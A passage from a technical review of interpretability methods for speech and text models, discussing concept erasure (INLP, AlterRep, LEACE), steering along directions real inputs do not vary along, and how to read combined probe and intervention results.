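INLP and AlterRep use the same classifiers, so the large gap in completeness comes from INLP erasing the value while AlterRep switches it. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure scores low because every English subject has a number. An erased activation therefore matches no real input, and it is unclear what the separate probe should predict from it. If so, part of the low score reflects the measurement rather than the erasure. The model's later layers have never received such activations either, so their response is also uncertain. In the first nine layers, the nonlinear methods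 did better than AlterRep, so the ranking in the table holds only near the output.

Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE. LEACE guarantees only that linear predictors cannot recover the attribute, and the next layer of a speech model is not linear. Suppose unvoiced frames lie at 0 along some direction, while half the voiced frames lie at +3 and half at −3. Voiced and unvoiced frames both average 0, so LEACE changes nothing, but a later layer can recover voicing by computing the distance from 0.

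Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, tested LEACE by a stricter standard in text models, using concepts such as grammatical number and the sentiment of restaurant reviews. They split each activation into the part that LEACE assigns to the concept and the remainder, then paired concept parts with remainders from different contexts so that neither could predict the other. They calculated how much information about the concept was still present in the model's own next-word probabilities, rather than training another probe.

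After the concept part was erased, the rest of the representation still carried, on average, about 36% of the information about the concept. The concept part alone carried only 50%, along with about 23% of the model's other information about the next word. Erasure was therefore incomplete and also removed information unrelated to the concept. Guerner and colleagues can't tell whether the cause is correlated properties or nonlinear encoding.

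Correlated properties would also cause problems in speech. The difference of means for voicing includes some nasality, so an eraser that makes the voiced and voiceless averages equal removes that nasality too. If a recogniser then confuses "mat" with "bat", the lost nasality may be the cause. Using matched pairs of consonants would reduce this risk, as it does for the difference of means.

### Directions that real speech doesn't vary along

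Steering can also succeed by changing a unit that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose one unit is 0 for every real recording, but the output layer adds five times its value to the score for "happy". Adding 1 to that unit makes the model answer "happy".

Adding random vectors of the same length is also a useful control, but it wouldn't expose the idle unit in this example, because few random vectors point toward it. Comparing the steered activations with the range found in real recordings would expose it. Clamping makes it easy to keep activations within this range, as long as the target value is within it. Strong steering often pushes them outside it, which is likely one reason larger shifts in *AudioSAE* destroyed Whisper's transcripts.

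A more direct test is to hold the activation's position along the direction at its average value, which removes the natural variation without adding anything new. If the model normally uses that variation, its answers should become less sensitive to the attribute. The answers would not change in the case of the idle unit.

### Combining a probe with an intervention

| | Changing the direction changes the output | Changing it has no clear effect |
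|---|---|---|
| **The probe succeeds** | The attribute is available and the output depends on this direction. With good controls, the model probably uses the attribute. | The attribute is available, but nothing shows that the model uses it here for this output. |
| **The probe fails** | The output is sensitive to the direction, but real speech may not vary along it with the attribute. | There is no evidence of either, for this layer and these methods. |

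A result in the top left cell is evidence that the model uses the attribute only if the effect is specific. Erasing voicing from a recogniser should turn "bat" into "pat" without changing the vowel. If every kind of error increases equally, the erasure has probably damaged the model in general, as text erasure seems to have done in Ultravox.

Speaking rate in the early blocks of the synthesis systems belongs in the top right cell. A null result there can mean that the model doesn't use the attribute, that it holds a second copy elsewhere, or that the intervention was too weak. The result also applies only to the output tested. For example, a recogniser might not use pitch to transcribe words but still need it to place a question mark.

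Phi-4-multimodal comes close to the bottom left cell. On one emotion corpus, probes on its audio encoder did worse than probes on a randomly initialised one, and the lens reached an AUC of only 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5. Steering still shifted its answers, though less than in the other three models. Swapping activations between real recordings also had a small effect, so the activations must contain some trace of the emotion. "The probe fails" here means that this trace is faint.

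The bottom right cell is the weakest basis for a conclusion, because both methods have failed and either could have failed even if the model has the attribute. Before reporting that a model lacks an attribute, a researcher should show that the same probe and intervention work on an attribute the model certainly uses. For a recogniser, phone identity is an obvious choice.
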